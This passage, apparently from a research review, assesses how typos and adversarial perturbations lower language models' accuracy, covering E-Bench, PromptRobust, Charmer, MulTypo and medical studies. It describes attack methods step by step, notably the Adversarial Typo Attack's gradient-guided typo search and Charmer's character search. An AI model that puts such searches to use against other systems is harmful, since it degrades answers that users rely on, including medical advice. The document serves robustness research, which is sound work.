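### Did people agree with the judge?

Three doctoral students checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They took 20 samples for each combination of seven kinds of perturbation and four of the models, 560 in all. Two students labelled each sample, and the third settled disagreements. For the typing attack, the students and GPT-4 agreed on 89% of samples, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

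That is good enough to trust an average over many prompts, but less reliable for individual models. The correlation on Llama 2 7b's answers was only 0.50, based on 20 samples. The team noticed that GPT-4 favoured longer answers. If a misspelling makes a model reply more briefly, for instance by asking what the user meant, the judge may penalise the reply for its length as well as its content. GPT-4 also judged its own answers, and the paper does not specify whether the judge saw the clean or the perturbed prompt. A judge that reads only the misspelled request could misunderstand it too.

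### What the 11.87 points measure

Zhang and colleagues describe the typing attack as simulating keyboard slips and OCR errors. Only one of its three programs, TextBugger, makes such errors, and it sometimes replaces a whole word instead. The paper doesn't break down the 205 prompts by program. If each program had handled a third, at most about 68 prompts would contain character errors. The 11.87 points are therefore the combined effect of misspellings, synonyms and rewritten sentences.

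PWWS's synonym swaps are a form of rewording, so the figures of 11.87 and 5.11 do not cleanly separate the effect of typos from that of paraphrases. They show that edits from attack programs did more harm than GPT-4's rewording, possibly because GPT-4 writes more natural English.

It is also unclear which model the attacks targeted, because Zhang and colleagues name only the toolkit. TextBugger and PWWS both need class probabilities, which answers to open-ended requests do not provide, so the programs probably used a classifier unrelated to any of the six chatbots. If so, the results measure how well errors chosen to fool one model transfer to others, and the 11.87 points are neither the worst a determined attacker could do nor the typical effect of a user's typing mistakes.

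With only 205 prompts, chance matters too. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one sample of prompts to another. If the clean and attacked runs were independent samples, the standard error of GPT-4's drop would be:

√(0.9396 × 0.0604 / 205 + 0.8865 × 0.1135 / 205) ≈ 0.0277

GPT-4's drop of 0.0531 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance. The other five models' drops are 3.0 to 3.4 standard errors, so the attack clearly did harm in general, but the evidence that it harmed GPT-4 is borderline.

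The two runs were not independent, because they used the same prompts. It would be better to count how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4's drop amounts to a net loss of about 11 prompts. If 11 answers went from winning to losing and none went the other way, the drop would be 3.4 standard errors. If 23 went from winning to losing and 12 went the other way, it would be only about 1.9. The published win rates are compatible with both cases.

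### Do larger models cope better?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models handle rewording better but that size makes no evident difference under the typing attack. The results on the 205 prompts hardly support the second claim. Vicuna's larger version lost slightly less than its smaller one, and GPT-4 lost half as much as GPT-3.5. Only Llama 2's larger version lost more than its smaller one, by 1.09 points, and chance could easily account for a difference that small.

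The claim fits the results better for the 600 prompts that GPT-4 had reworded before the team applied the attack. There were nine comparisons, one for each kind of rewording in each of the three model families, and the larger or newer model had the bigger drop in seven.

The size of the drop is a misleading guide to which model to choose, because a stronger model has more points to lose. On paraphrased prompts, the attack lowered Llama 2 13b's score by 38.50 points and the 7b version's by 28.83, but the 13b version started much higher and still finished ahead, at 39.50% against 33.17%. In all nine comparisons, the larger or newer model gave better answers after the attack.

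### Rewording and attack combined

Rewording and the attack did far more damage together than either did alone. In its results for the combination, the paper measures the attack's effect from the reworded prompts rather than the originals, so its figures leave out what rewording had already cost. Adding that back gives the total fall:

| Rewording | Drop from rewording | Further drop from the attack | Total fall | Rewording drop plus 11.87 |
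|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 4.78 | 32.51 | 37.29 | 16.65 |
| Simplification | 4.09 | 30.99 | 35.08 | 15.96 |
| Colloquialism | 6.46 | 25.24 | 31.70 | 18.33 |

The total effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects (last two columns). It is about twice the sum for paraphrased and simplified prompts, and 1.7 times the sum for colloquial ones. GPT-4's win rate on the paraphrased set fell from 95.48% to 58.00%. The paper also reports an overall drop of 25.15 points under attack, but three of the four groups in that average had already been reworded, so it should not be quoted as the effect of typing errors alone.

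The sum in the last column mixes results from different prompts, because the 11.87 comes from the 205 prompts and the rewording drops come from the 600. This is unlikely to explain the gap, since the team chose the 205 at random and the models' clean win rates on the two sets are almost the same (82.69% and 81.41%).

A more likely explanation is that the attack made different edits to the two sets. Under attack, the 205 prompts gained an average of 0.02 words each, while the reworded ones gained about 0.84, judging by the average length of all 805 attacked prompts. Swapping or dropping a letter doesn't change the number of words, but inserting a space does, and rewriting a sentence can. The attack therefore probably inserted more spaces or rewrote more sentences in the reworded prompts. Attacking the same 600 prompts without rewording them would settle the matter, but the published results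 don't include that run.

### Newer models and ordinary typos

Few researchers have repeated this kind of test on newer models. The closest successor is by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They used MulTypo, the keyboard-based typo generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, so all their character errors are of kinds that a typist could make. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small models on three sets of open-ended tasks:

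- AlpacaFarm works much like AlpacaEval. GPT-4o chooses between the model's answer and a reference, and a tie counts as half a win.
- MT-Bench consists of conversations with several turns, which GPT-4o rates for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity.
- IFEval needs no judge. Its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as using a certain character at least four times.

The table compares clean prompts with prompts at the highest typo rate, 70 typos per 100 words. This is seven times the edit rate that Zhang and colleagues state for E-Bench.

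| Model | AlpacaFarm win rate | IFEval compliance | MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% → 91.4% | 78.4% → 52.9% | 4.40 → 4.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.2% → 71.1% | 74.7% → 55.5% | 4.11 → 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% → 39.4% | 56.7% → 43.4% | 3.66 → 3.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.9% → 56.4% | 56.0% → 37.7% | 3.54 → 3.07 |

GPT-5.2 lost less than a point on AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 had lost 5.31 points in E-Bench from far fewer edits, although those edits included synonyms and rewritten sentences. On IFEval, however, GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 points, about a third of its original score and more than any other model in the study.

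Part of the contrast comes from the measures. GPT-5.2 beats the AlpacaFarm reference so often that its answers could get somewhat worse without losing the comparison. On MT-Bench, which rates answers without depending on a reference, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 5%, while the small models' scores fell by 13% to 14%.

The tasks also differ in how much they depend on exact wording. A model can answer "Give me tips for a job intervew" well despite the typo. But if a typo turns the required keyword "harvest" into "harvesr", the model has to guess which word the checking program will look for. MulTypo leaves numbers alone but can damage keywords, names and phrases that the answer must repeat. Some of the drop in IFEval scores may therefore come from typos that destroyed information no reader could recover with certainty. Liu and colleagues did not separate such cases from plain misunderstandings.

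*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports that a few of IFEval's supposedly clean prompts contained typos. In one, the number of asterisks in a row did not match the number stated in the instructions, and the researchers had to correct it to six. Such a small error would not matter in a request for advice, but here it changes which answer counts as correct.

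Liu and colleagues also combined typos with a different kind of rewording. They used a program to rewrite the prompts in the style of beginners in English with eight first languages, then added typos with MulTypo. On AlpacaFarm, the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by 1.8 points on average, and by 5.1 points for GPT-5.2. On IFEval, the average combined loss was about equal to the sum. In E-Bench, which used different models and rewording, the excess was 13 to 21 points. Liu's much smaller excess makes it less likely that typos and unusual wording amplify each other strongly in general.

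At the highest typo rate, the combination lowered all four MT-Bench ratings by nearly the same amount, 0.75 to 0.77 points. Liu and colleagues infer from this that the errors may interfere with understanding the request rather than with later reasoning, as the E-Bench annotators also thought. But a judge whose overall impression influences every rating would produce the same pattern.

### Spelling as one part of fluency

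Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests for writing help that Chinese-speaking users had sent to chatbots and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of skill. The translations varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and "mechanics", which covers spelling, punctuation, capital letters and formatting. Thirty-four open-weight models answered 5,000 of these prompts. Another model judged the answers, using a good translation of each request as a guide to what the user had meant.

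On average, each additional point on a four-point fluency scale was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. Content and mechanics had the strongest effects. At the top of that range, going from the best mechanics to the worst would lower answer quality by 0.42 points. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a model ten times larger scores 0.21 points higher, so a 0.42-point loss would offset roughly a hundredfold increase in size.

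The models rarely copied misspellings into their answers, which matters to people who ask for help with an email because they spell poorly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap in quality than vocabulary and the organisation of ideas do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that mechanics mattered more than vocabulary.

The study also doesn't isolate typos, because mechanics includes punctuation and formatting, and the translating model sometimes changed other aspects along with the one it was meant to vary. The judge's scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of two human raters. The study is better evidence that careless writing slightly lowers the quality of answers than that misspellings in particular do.

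### Typos in requests for medical advice

Answers can change in ways that matter to the person asking even when average quality drops only slightly. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typos to patients' messages and had GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model reply in free text. Another model then extracted three recommendations from each reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test.

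Because chatbots can answer the same message differently, the team also measured how often the advice changed when an identical message was repeated. E-Bench has no such control. Advice about managing at home changed 7.01 percentage points more often with typos than with repeated clean messages, and advice about seeing a clinician changed 3.14 points more often. Dramatic language had larger effects, of 12.93 and 5.42 points respectively.

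Much of this was instability rather than a consistent shift towards recommending less care. Typos did not significantly increase the share of patients whose advice changed to managing at home, but there was a 1.79 percentage point increase in the share who were wrongly given that advice.

In a separate test with 1,333 cases, Gourabathina and colleagues compared the models' free-text diagnoses with those of clinicians. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on whether the model received a written summary or held a conversation. Putting the whole text in lower case lowered it by 6.3% to 7.7%, and changing the patient's gender by 7.4% to 7.7%. Because such different edits caused similar losses, the losses seem more likely to come from a general sensitivity to any change in the text, or from something else the altered runs had in common, than from misspelling in particular.

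Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, report milder effects. They altered questions about patients' medical notes by adding typos, substituting words that sound alike (such as "heel" for "heal"), or deleting words. In 37 of 54 combinations of model and perturbation, the answers scored higher than before or lost less than 5% of their original score. Across all the tasks in the study, typos did the least harm and deleted words the most. However, they scored answers to questions with ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference, so an answer that gives the wrong dose can still score well.

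## Searched typos aimed at language models

Researchers don't need a judge for questions with one correct answer, because they can count how many answers become wrong when they add typos. Since 2023, several teams have used such questions to search for the typos that most reduce a language model's accuracy.

### PromptRobust and the attacked instruction

PromptRobust was the first large test of this kind. Zhu and colleagues released it in June 2023 as PromptBench and later renamed it, so some papers cite it under the old name.

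Each prompt in the test combines an instruction, such as a request to label a text "positive" or "negative", with a sample, such as a sentence from a film review. The attacks change only the instruction, and the model then applies the damaged instruction to hundreds of clean samples. Half the prompts also contain three solved examples.

The team adapted seven attacks. The last column gives the average performance drop rate, the share of the original score that the models lost.

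| Level | Attack | Change to the instruction | Average drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Misspells words | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 17% |
| Word | TextFooler | Replaces words with synonyms | 31% |
| Word | BertAttack | Replaces words with others that fit the context | 33% |
| Sentence | CheckList | Adds a random string of letters and digits | 12% |
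| Sentence | StressTest | Adds a phrase such as "and true is true" | 11% |
| Meaning | Semantic | Rewrites the instruction by way of another language | 22% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, but its own results support only 31% to 33%.

The tests covered 13 datasets, with tasks ranging from grammar judgements to translation and mathematics. Three of the nine models did too poorly on clean prompts to be worth attacking, which left Flan-T5-large, Vicuna-13B, Llama2-13B-chat, Flan-UL2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. All of these are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

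TextBugger's drop rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, more than the average itself. It lowered scores by 39% on grammar judgements but only 9% on reading comprehension and 6% on translating United Nations documents. Across all seven attacks, scores fell 21% when prompts included solved examples, compared with 33% to 34% when they didn't.

Vicuna's score fell the most, by 69% on average and by 83% on film reviews. An 83% drop would leave even a perfect score at 17%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two labels. Vicuna therefore probably failed to give a valid label for many of the reviews, rather than misjudging them. A damaged instruction can stop a model from doing the task at all, even when the model could still understand the sample.

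### Why word substitution did more harm

Word attacks did more harm partly because they could change what the instruction asked for. One instruction told a "mathematics instructor" to "calculate the answer". TextBugger, a character attack, changed the words to "instructorr" and "answers", which left the meaning clear, while TextFooler, a word attack, changed "answer" to "address".

Zhu and colleagues checked for such changes by asking five volunteers to compare 100 altered prompts with the originals. On average, the volunteers accepted 85% of them, the figure given in the first section. They rejected an instruction to "pause between" two labels instead of choosing between them, and accepted one with the typos "Lool", "deciRe" and "grammXatically". But they accepted an instruction to resolve a "mathematical answer" where the original had a "mathematical question". The team reports that its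 conclusions held after it removed the unacceptable prompts, although a lenient check would miss some changes of meaning.

The other reason is that TextBugger and DeepWordBug don't search very thoroughly. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, built a stronger character attack called Charmer. It places a space at each position in the text to find where a change does the most harm. It then tries every character in its alphabet at the most sensitive positions, keeps the most damaging edit, and measures all the positions again before the next edit. To save time on large models, the team used a faster version that looks only within the most important tokens and tries one position per round.

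The attacks targeted Llama 2-Chat 7B on three classification tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). Each table cell gives the share of labels flipped, followed by the average edit distance.

| Attack | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 41.9%, 9.0 edits | 58.9%, 10.6 edits | 79.6%, 7.8 edits |
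| TextFooler (word substitution) | 85.8%, 20.9 edits | 64.0%, 18.0 edits | 86.4%, 8.9 edits |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.5%, 2.6 edits | 93.5%, 2.4 edits | 97.1%, 1.7 edits |

With a better search, two or three character edits did more damage than whole-word substitution. PromptRobust's ranking therefore compares particular algorithms and doesn't show that models tolerate misspellings better than synonyms. However, not all of Charmer's edits are plausible typing errors, because it can insert any character that occurs in the dataset, regardless of where it is on the keyboard.

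### The Adversarial Typo Attack

In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) put the typos in the question instead of the instruction. Their Adversarial Typo Attack (ATA) targets models that write out their reasoning before answering.

Such a model doesn't return a probability for the correct answer, which TextBugger and PWWS both need. Gan and colleagues instead use the probability that the model will reply with one fixed sentence, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." Anyone with a copy of the model can calculate this for any question, without knowing the right answer. The attack minimises the loss

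L(T | Q′) = −log p(T | Q′)

where T is the fixed sentence and Q′ is the question with typos. The loss falls as the sentence becomes more probable. The search works in rounds:

1. Use gradients to find the k words in the question that affect the loss most.
2. Choose one of these words at random, then a random letter in it, then a random typo for that letter. Do this B times to get B candidate questions, each with one new typo.
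3. Calculate the loss for every candidate and keep the question with the lowest.
4. Start the next round from that question, and stop after the planned number of edits.

Suppose that in one round "beec" for "beef" gives a loss of 20 and "jrky" for "jerky" gives 22. The algorithm keeps "beec" because a loss lower by 2 makes the fixed sentence e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The sentence still has a probability of only about 2 in a billion, and the algorithm uses it only to guide the search. Gan and colleagues then measure accuracy, and in their published examples the model reasons its way to a wrong answer instead of declining.

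The attack makes four kinds of typo: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, dropping a letter and adding a space. It doesn't swap letters. It doesn't change any solved examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step", which prompts the model to reason.

The team ran the search on four small open-weight models. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits | Drop rate at 8 edits |
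|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 15.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 70% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% | 56% |
| Gemma-7B | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% | 42% |

A single typo lowered Mistral-7B's score by 5.1 points, and eight typos more than halved the number of questions it answered correctly. Eight typos did less damage on two broader tests, lowering its score from 50.0% to 34.6% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 54.6% to 42.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects.

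### Searched typos against random ones

Gan and colleagues also made four random edits to each question, drawn from the same list of typos. The table gives the average loss across the three tests, in percentage points.

| Model | Four random typos | Four searched typos |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.6 | 9.7 |

(The paper prints 6.3 for the search on Gemma-7B, but the average scores beside it, 45.3% and 37.0%, differ by 8.3. Vicuna-33B's searched typos came from the attack on Mistral-7B.)

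The search shows that a handful of small typos can make Mistral-7B fail many questions it otherwise answers correctly, but it doesn't show that users make those typos. Random typos caused a loss 4% to 22% as large as the searched typos did. The random figures are the better guide to everyday use, although real typos aren't random either.

The search is also not guaranteed to find the worst case, because it samples only some of the possible typos, never undoes an edit, and optimizes for the fixed sentence rather than a wrong answer. A more thorough attack with eight edits could lower Mistral-7B's accuracy below 19.2%.

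For comparison, the team applied PromptRobust's version of DeepWordBug to the instructions for BBH and MMLU, which lowered each of the three models' scores by only 0.1 points. The BBH prompts contained three solved examples and the MMLU prompts contained five, which probably made the task clear even when the instruction was garbled. When a user supplies examples, a typo in the question is likely to matter much more than one in the instruction.

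### Transfer to larger models

Gan and colleagues then gave the questions they had edited to mislead Mistral-7B to larger models. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 33.4% | 32.4% | 30.8% | 26.2% | 24.3% | 5.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% | 9.0 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 8.3 |
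| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% | 3.5 |

The Vicuna models and Mixtral lost an average of 5.0, 9.0 and 8.3 points over the four edit counts. With eight edits, they lost 9.1, 15.7 and 15.1 points.

In PromptRobust, by contrast, edits hardly transferred between models. Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging instructions that TextBugger had produced against ChatGPT and tried them on three other models. The average drop rates were between −1% and 2%, so one or two of the models did no worse than before.

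The difference may come from what the edits damage. A typo in an instruction such as "classify this review" can make one model fail but not another, because models may process the misspelt word differently. A mathematics problem contains facts that every model needs to solve it. Four random typos lowered Vicuna-33B's score by only 0.6 points, while four typos chosen against Mistral-7B lowered it by 9.7, so the search seems to have found words that matter to both models.

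Gan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's small losses to human-like comprehension. Weak transfer could also explain them, because GPT-4 received only typos chosen to mislead a much smaller model. Zhu and colleagues give the same warning about GPT-4's apparent robustness in PromptRobust. GPT-4 also answered only 100 questions from each test, so a loss of 3.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three or four questions.

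The team published the edited questions from all three tests as a benchmark called R²ATA. Of the edited words, 48.9% are nouns, 16.7% are verbs and 14.9% are adjectives. In the mathematics problems, the search often picked words that help determine the calculation, such as "many", "much", "two", "each" and "total". The most common edit was an extra space.

A fixed benchmark such as R²ATA takes little compute to run and works on models whose weights are secret. However, its typos were chosen by attacking older models, so a search aimed at a new model might find other typos that cause errors even if that model scores well on the benchmark.

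### Do the edits preserve the question?

If a typo changes what a question means, a different answer is not a failure. Gan and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice their edits. They support this with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of tokens that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, which stayed above 0.8 after eight edits. But the coefficient doesn't measure whether the meaning stayed the same, and the team didn't test whether people could still answer the questions.

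One published example asks for the price of a stick of beef jerky when a bag of 30 costs $18 and is $3 off. After four edits, "beef" is "beec" and the second "jerky" is "jer kg". The text looks odd, but the numbers are intact and the answer is still 50 cents.

One multiple-choice example is harder to defend. It asks which quality an objective should not have: broad, achievable, measurable or time-bound. The first edit deletes one letter, turning "Time-bound" into "Tie-bound". A reader who knows the usual advice on setting objectives will recognise the misprint and answer "broad". Someone who takes the words literally could reasonably pick "Tie-bound", since objectives have nothing to do with ties.

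Gan and colleagues describe the extra spaces as accidental double spaces between words, which a reader would easily miss. But their examples also include spaces inside words, as in "jer kg" and "object ve", the second of which has lost a letter too. Spaces inside words are closer to TextBugger's inserted spaces, which people found the easiest of its edits to spot.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that an attack on a classifier may destroy a single word, as long as the sentence keeps its meaning. This is reasonable for a film review, where other words usually convey the same verdict. But in a mathematics problem, a word such as "each" or "two" may appear only once, and readers may be unable to work it out from the rest of the text. The convincing test would be to have people solve the edited problems, and to count a model's error only where those people still reached the original answer.

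### Newer models and reasoning models

Most published searches for harmful typos still use models from 2023 and 2024. ATA needs a model's weights to calculate gradients, so it is difficult to repeat on the leading commercial models, whose weights aren't released. It may also be poorly suited to reasoning models, because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and the probability of an immediate apology may be a poor predictor of the final answer.

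Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked models without using their weights or probabilities. They asked the model to state its confidence with each answer, for example "A, 80%", and changed TextBugger so that it ranked words by how much deleting each one lowered that number. A second attack kept trying random typos to lower the confidence.

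On medical exam questions answered with only a letter and a confidence figure, the TextBugger version changed 13.6% of the answers that Llama-3-8B had originally got right and 4.9% of those GPT-3.5 had got right. The repeated random typos changed 75.0% and 62.2%, respectively. TextBugger probably changed so few because stated confidence is a poor guide for a search. The attack lowered Llama's confidence on only 7% of these questions. The random attack was unguided and relied on repetition, averaging about 25 rounds when it succeeded against Llama, so its results are weak evidence of how two or three typos in a message would affect the answer.

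The paper also reports that repeated typos changed 100% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when the model reasoned step by step. The percentages for all four attacks in that comparison are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the model gave only about seven correct answers before the attacks.

*MSCR* (2025) searches for word replacements rather than character errors, so its results don't measure typos, but it does cover small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Its attack made the answers of the 12 models in one comparison 1.04 to 1.54 times as long, so altered wording can make a model more expensive to run as well as less accurate. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) puts the errors in documents that a system looks up before answering. Its attack uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies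 the most successful edits over many generations, to target both the program that finds the documents and the model that reads them.

The closest thing to a typo search on recent frontier models is the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), which altered olympiad-style mathematics problems in several ways and published examples where accuracy fell. Typos reduced accuracy from 60% to 30% for Qwen3.5 on one problem and for Gemini 3.1 Pro on another. Because the examples were selected for their drops in accuracy, they show that harmful typos still exist for strong models, but not how common they are.

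The largest losses on a current reasoning model come from random typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not the PromptRobust team, altered one character in 10% of the words. Across four tests, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. Swapped letters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points. More reasoning made the model more vulnerable to typos, although its accuracy on clean questions was almost the same in both settings.

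These losses are surprisingly large next to those of Gan and colleagues. On GSM8K, the 2026 team's random neighbouring-key errors lowered the accuracy of a slightly later version of Mistral-7B from 39.7% to 27.6%, a loss of 12.1 points, and random swaps lowered it to 20.1%, a loss of 19.6 points. A 10% error rate means about four typos in the 37-word jerky problem. In Gan and colleagues' test, four random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 4.5 points, to 39.2%, and four searched typos lowered it by 16.6 points, to 27.1%. The 2026 team's random swaps therefore lowered accuracy more than the searched typos did, and its neighbouring-key errors lowered it far more than Gan and colleagues' random typos.

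The 2026 results also differ between runs. In the main experiment, neighbouring-key errors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 69.8% to 51.8%, and swaps lowered it to 42.0%. In a smaller run with the same model, test and error rate, neighbouring-key errors lowered the score from 69.4% to 64.2%, and swaps lowered it to 68.2%.

Typos in numbers may explain some of the larger losses. Zhu and colleagues report that numeric tokens dominate the failures on GSM8K, which suggests that their typos changed numbers in the problems. If a typo turns 18 into 81, a model that calculates correctly with 81 will still be marked wrong.

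## Simulated typing errors across languages and keyboards

Random typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by less than 5 points in one of the studies just described and by almost 20 in another, at about the same error rate. The gap probably comes from how the two teams made their typos. Other researchers have tried to imitate typists more closely, using keyboards for more than a dozen languages. In some of those languages, software converts the keystrokes into characters, so one wrong key can change a whole word.

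### How MulTypo imitates a typist

Zhao and colleagues built their typo generator, MulTypo, around the keyboard layouts of 12 languages, from English and French to Armenian and Tamil. The researcher sets a rate, such as 40 typos per 100 words, and the program adds one typo at a time:

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. In the store prompt from the first section, the seven-letter "returns" is about 1.9 times as likely to be the target as the two-letter "in".
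2. It picks a position in the word. It never picks the first letter, because typists seldom get the start of a word wrong, and the last letter is twice as likely as the second.
3. It picks an error. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a 28.25% chance, and insertion has 15.25%. Wrong and extra letters come from the key directly to the left or right.
4. It halves the word's chance of being picked again, which spreads the typos over the text.

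MulTypo skips numbers, including those written as words, such as "hundred". Zhao and colleagues accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic.

To check whether MulTypo's typos look realistic, the team showed each rater 30 sentences with typos in a language the rater chose. Half came from MulTypo and half from a naive program that made the same four kinds of error but ignored the keyboard layout. English raters judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive program's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. Sentences with more typos looked less natural. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the raters had only basic knowledge of the language, so those ratings are less reliable.

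The choice of generator also greatly affects models' accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B on the same school mathematics problems with typos from three sources: MulTypo, the naive program, and WikiTypo, a collection of corrections from Wikipedia's edit history. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, averaged over four languages.

| Typos per 100 words | Naive program | WikiTypo | MulTypo |
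|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

At the highest typo rate, the model answered more than three times as many problems correctly with MulTypo's errors as with the naive program's. Across five tasks and three typo rates, MulTypo was the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues write that it generally falls between the other two. They suggest that models' training text already contained realistic typos. Some of WikiTypo's corrections also replace a word with one of a different meaning, which would make it harsher than typing errors alone.

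### What MulTypo's errors cost 18 open models

The main experiment covered three families of open-weight models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, in three sizes each. The team tested each model both as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow requests. They added typos to the test questions and passages but not to the instructions.

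Typos lowered scores least on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's XNLI score hardly changed at 10 typos per 100 words, while its score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test, fell from just over 50% to about 45% at the same rate. Scores fell most on the mathematics problems. Gemma's instruction-tuned models dropped from about 48% to 33% at 40 typos per 100 words, even though the numbers in the problems were intact, so damaged numbers cannot be the only reason typos hurt mathematics scores.

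Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost as many points to typos as the base models, or more. Giving Gemma and Qwen three solved examples in the prompt instead of none raised their scores but barely changed the gap between clean and mistyped questions. Solved examples did reduce the damage in PromptRobust, where the errors were in the instruction.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude from the performance drop rate that larger models are somewhat more robust. The table gives that rate at 10 typos per 100 words, along with the same loss in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

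| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9%, 2.4 points | 5.7%, 2.9 points | 3.7%, 2.3 points |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5%, 1.7 points | 7.9%, 2.5 points | 4.3%, 1.7 points |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7%, 1.7 points | 8.2%, 4.0 points | 5.7%, 2.9 points |

The large models lost about as many points as the small ones, or more. Their drop rates are lower in two families mainly because they started from higher scores. A user is still better off with the large model, because it gives more correct answers with typos than the small one does without them.

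### Which languages suffer most

At 10 typos per 100 words, Qwen lost 17.5% of its score in Bengali and 10.0% in Hindi, but only 3.3% in French. In Russian, Gemma lost 11.9% and OLMo 15.8%, although the web has plenty of Russian text to train on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models need both plenty of training text and a familiar script, such as the Latin alphabet, to stay accurate despite typos.

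The results only partly support their description of English as consistently the most robust language. Gemma's English score rose by 2.0%, but Qwen's fell by 5.6%, a larger drop than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. The comparison between languages is also rough because not every test includes every language.

Typos harmed Gemma's translations from English less than its translations into English. The typos are always in the source text, so the difference probably reflects how well the model reads each language rather than how well it writes it.

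In a harder test, Qwen3 models attempted 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in five languages. Typos lowered accuracy for nearly all of them, with the largest losses in Bengali and Russian at high typo rates.

MulTypo simulates only errors made on physical keyboards. People make different errors on touchscreens, and autocorrect then changes those errors. MulTypo also doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound of each character.

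### French: the same answer with less confidence

A typo can make a model favour the right answer less strongly without changing the answer it gives. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this in French with three kinds of change: leaving out apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), leaving out accents ("ecole" for "école"), and hitting neighbouring keys on the French AZERTY keyboard. Each question had a clean version, a lightly altered one, and a heavily altered one that kept all the light edits and added more. Keyboard typos affected 5% of words in the light version and 10% in the heavy one.

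These typos are mild. Each one replaces a single letter, never the first, in a word of at least four letters. The team discarded any typo that produced another common French word, and it left numbers and formulas unchanged.

At the higher level, keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models by 0.89 to 4.02 points, more than missing accents or apostrophes did. In the Qwen3 family, the 8B model lost 4.02 points, the 14B model 2.50 and the 32B model 0.89.

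Yu and colleagues also looked at the probabilities the models gave to each answer option. Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 90% on clean text and 60% after a typo. It answers correctly both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, but two other measures get worse:

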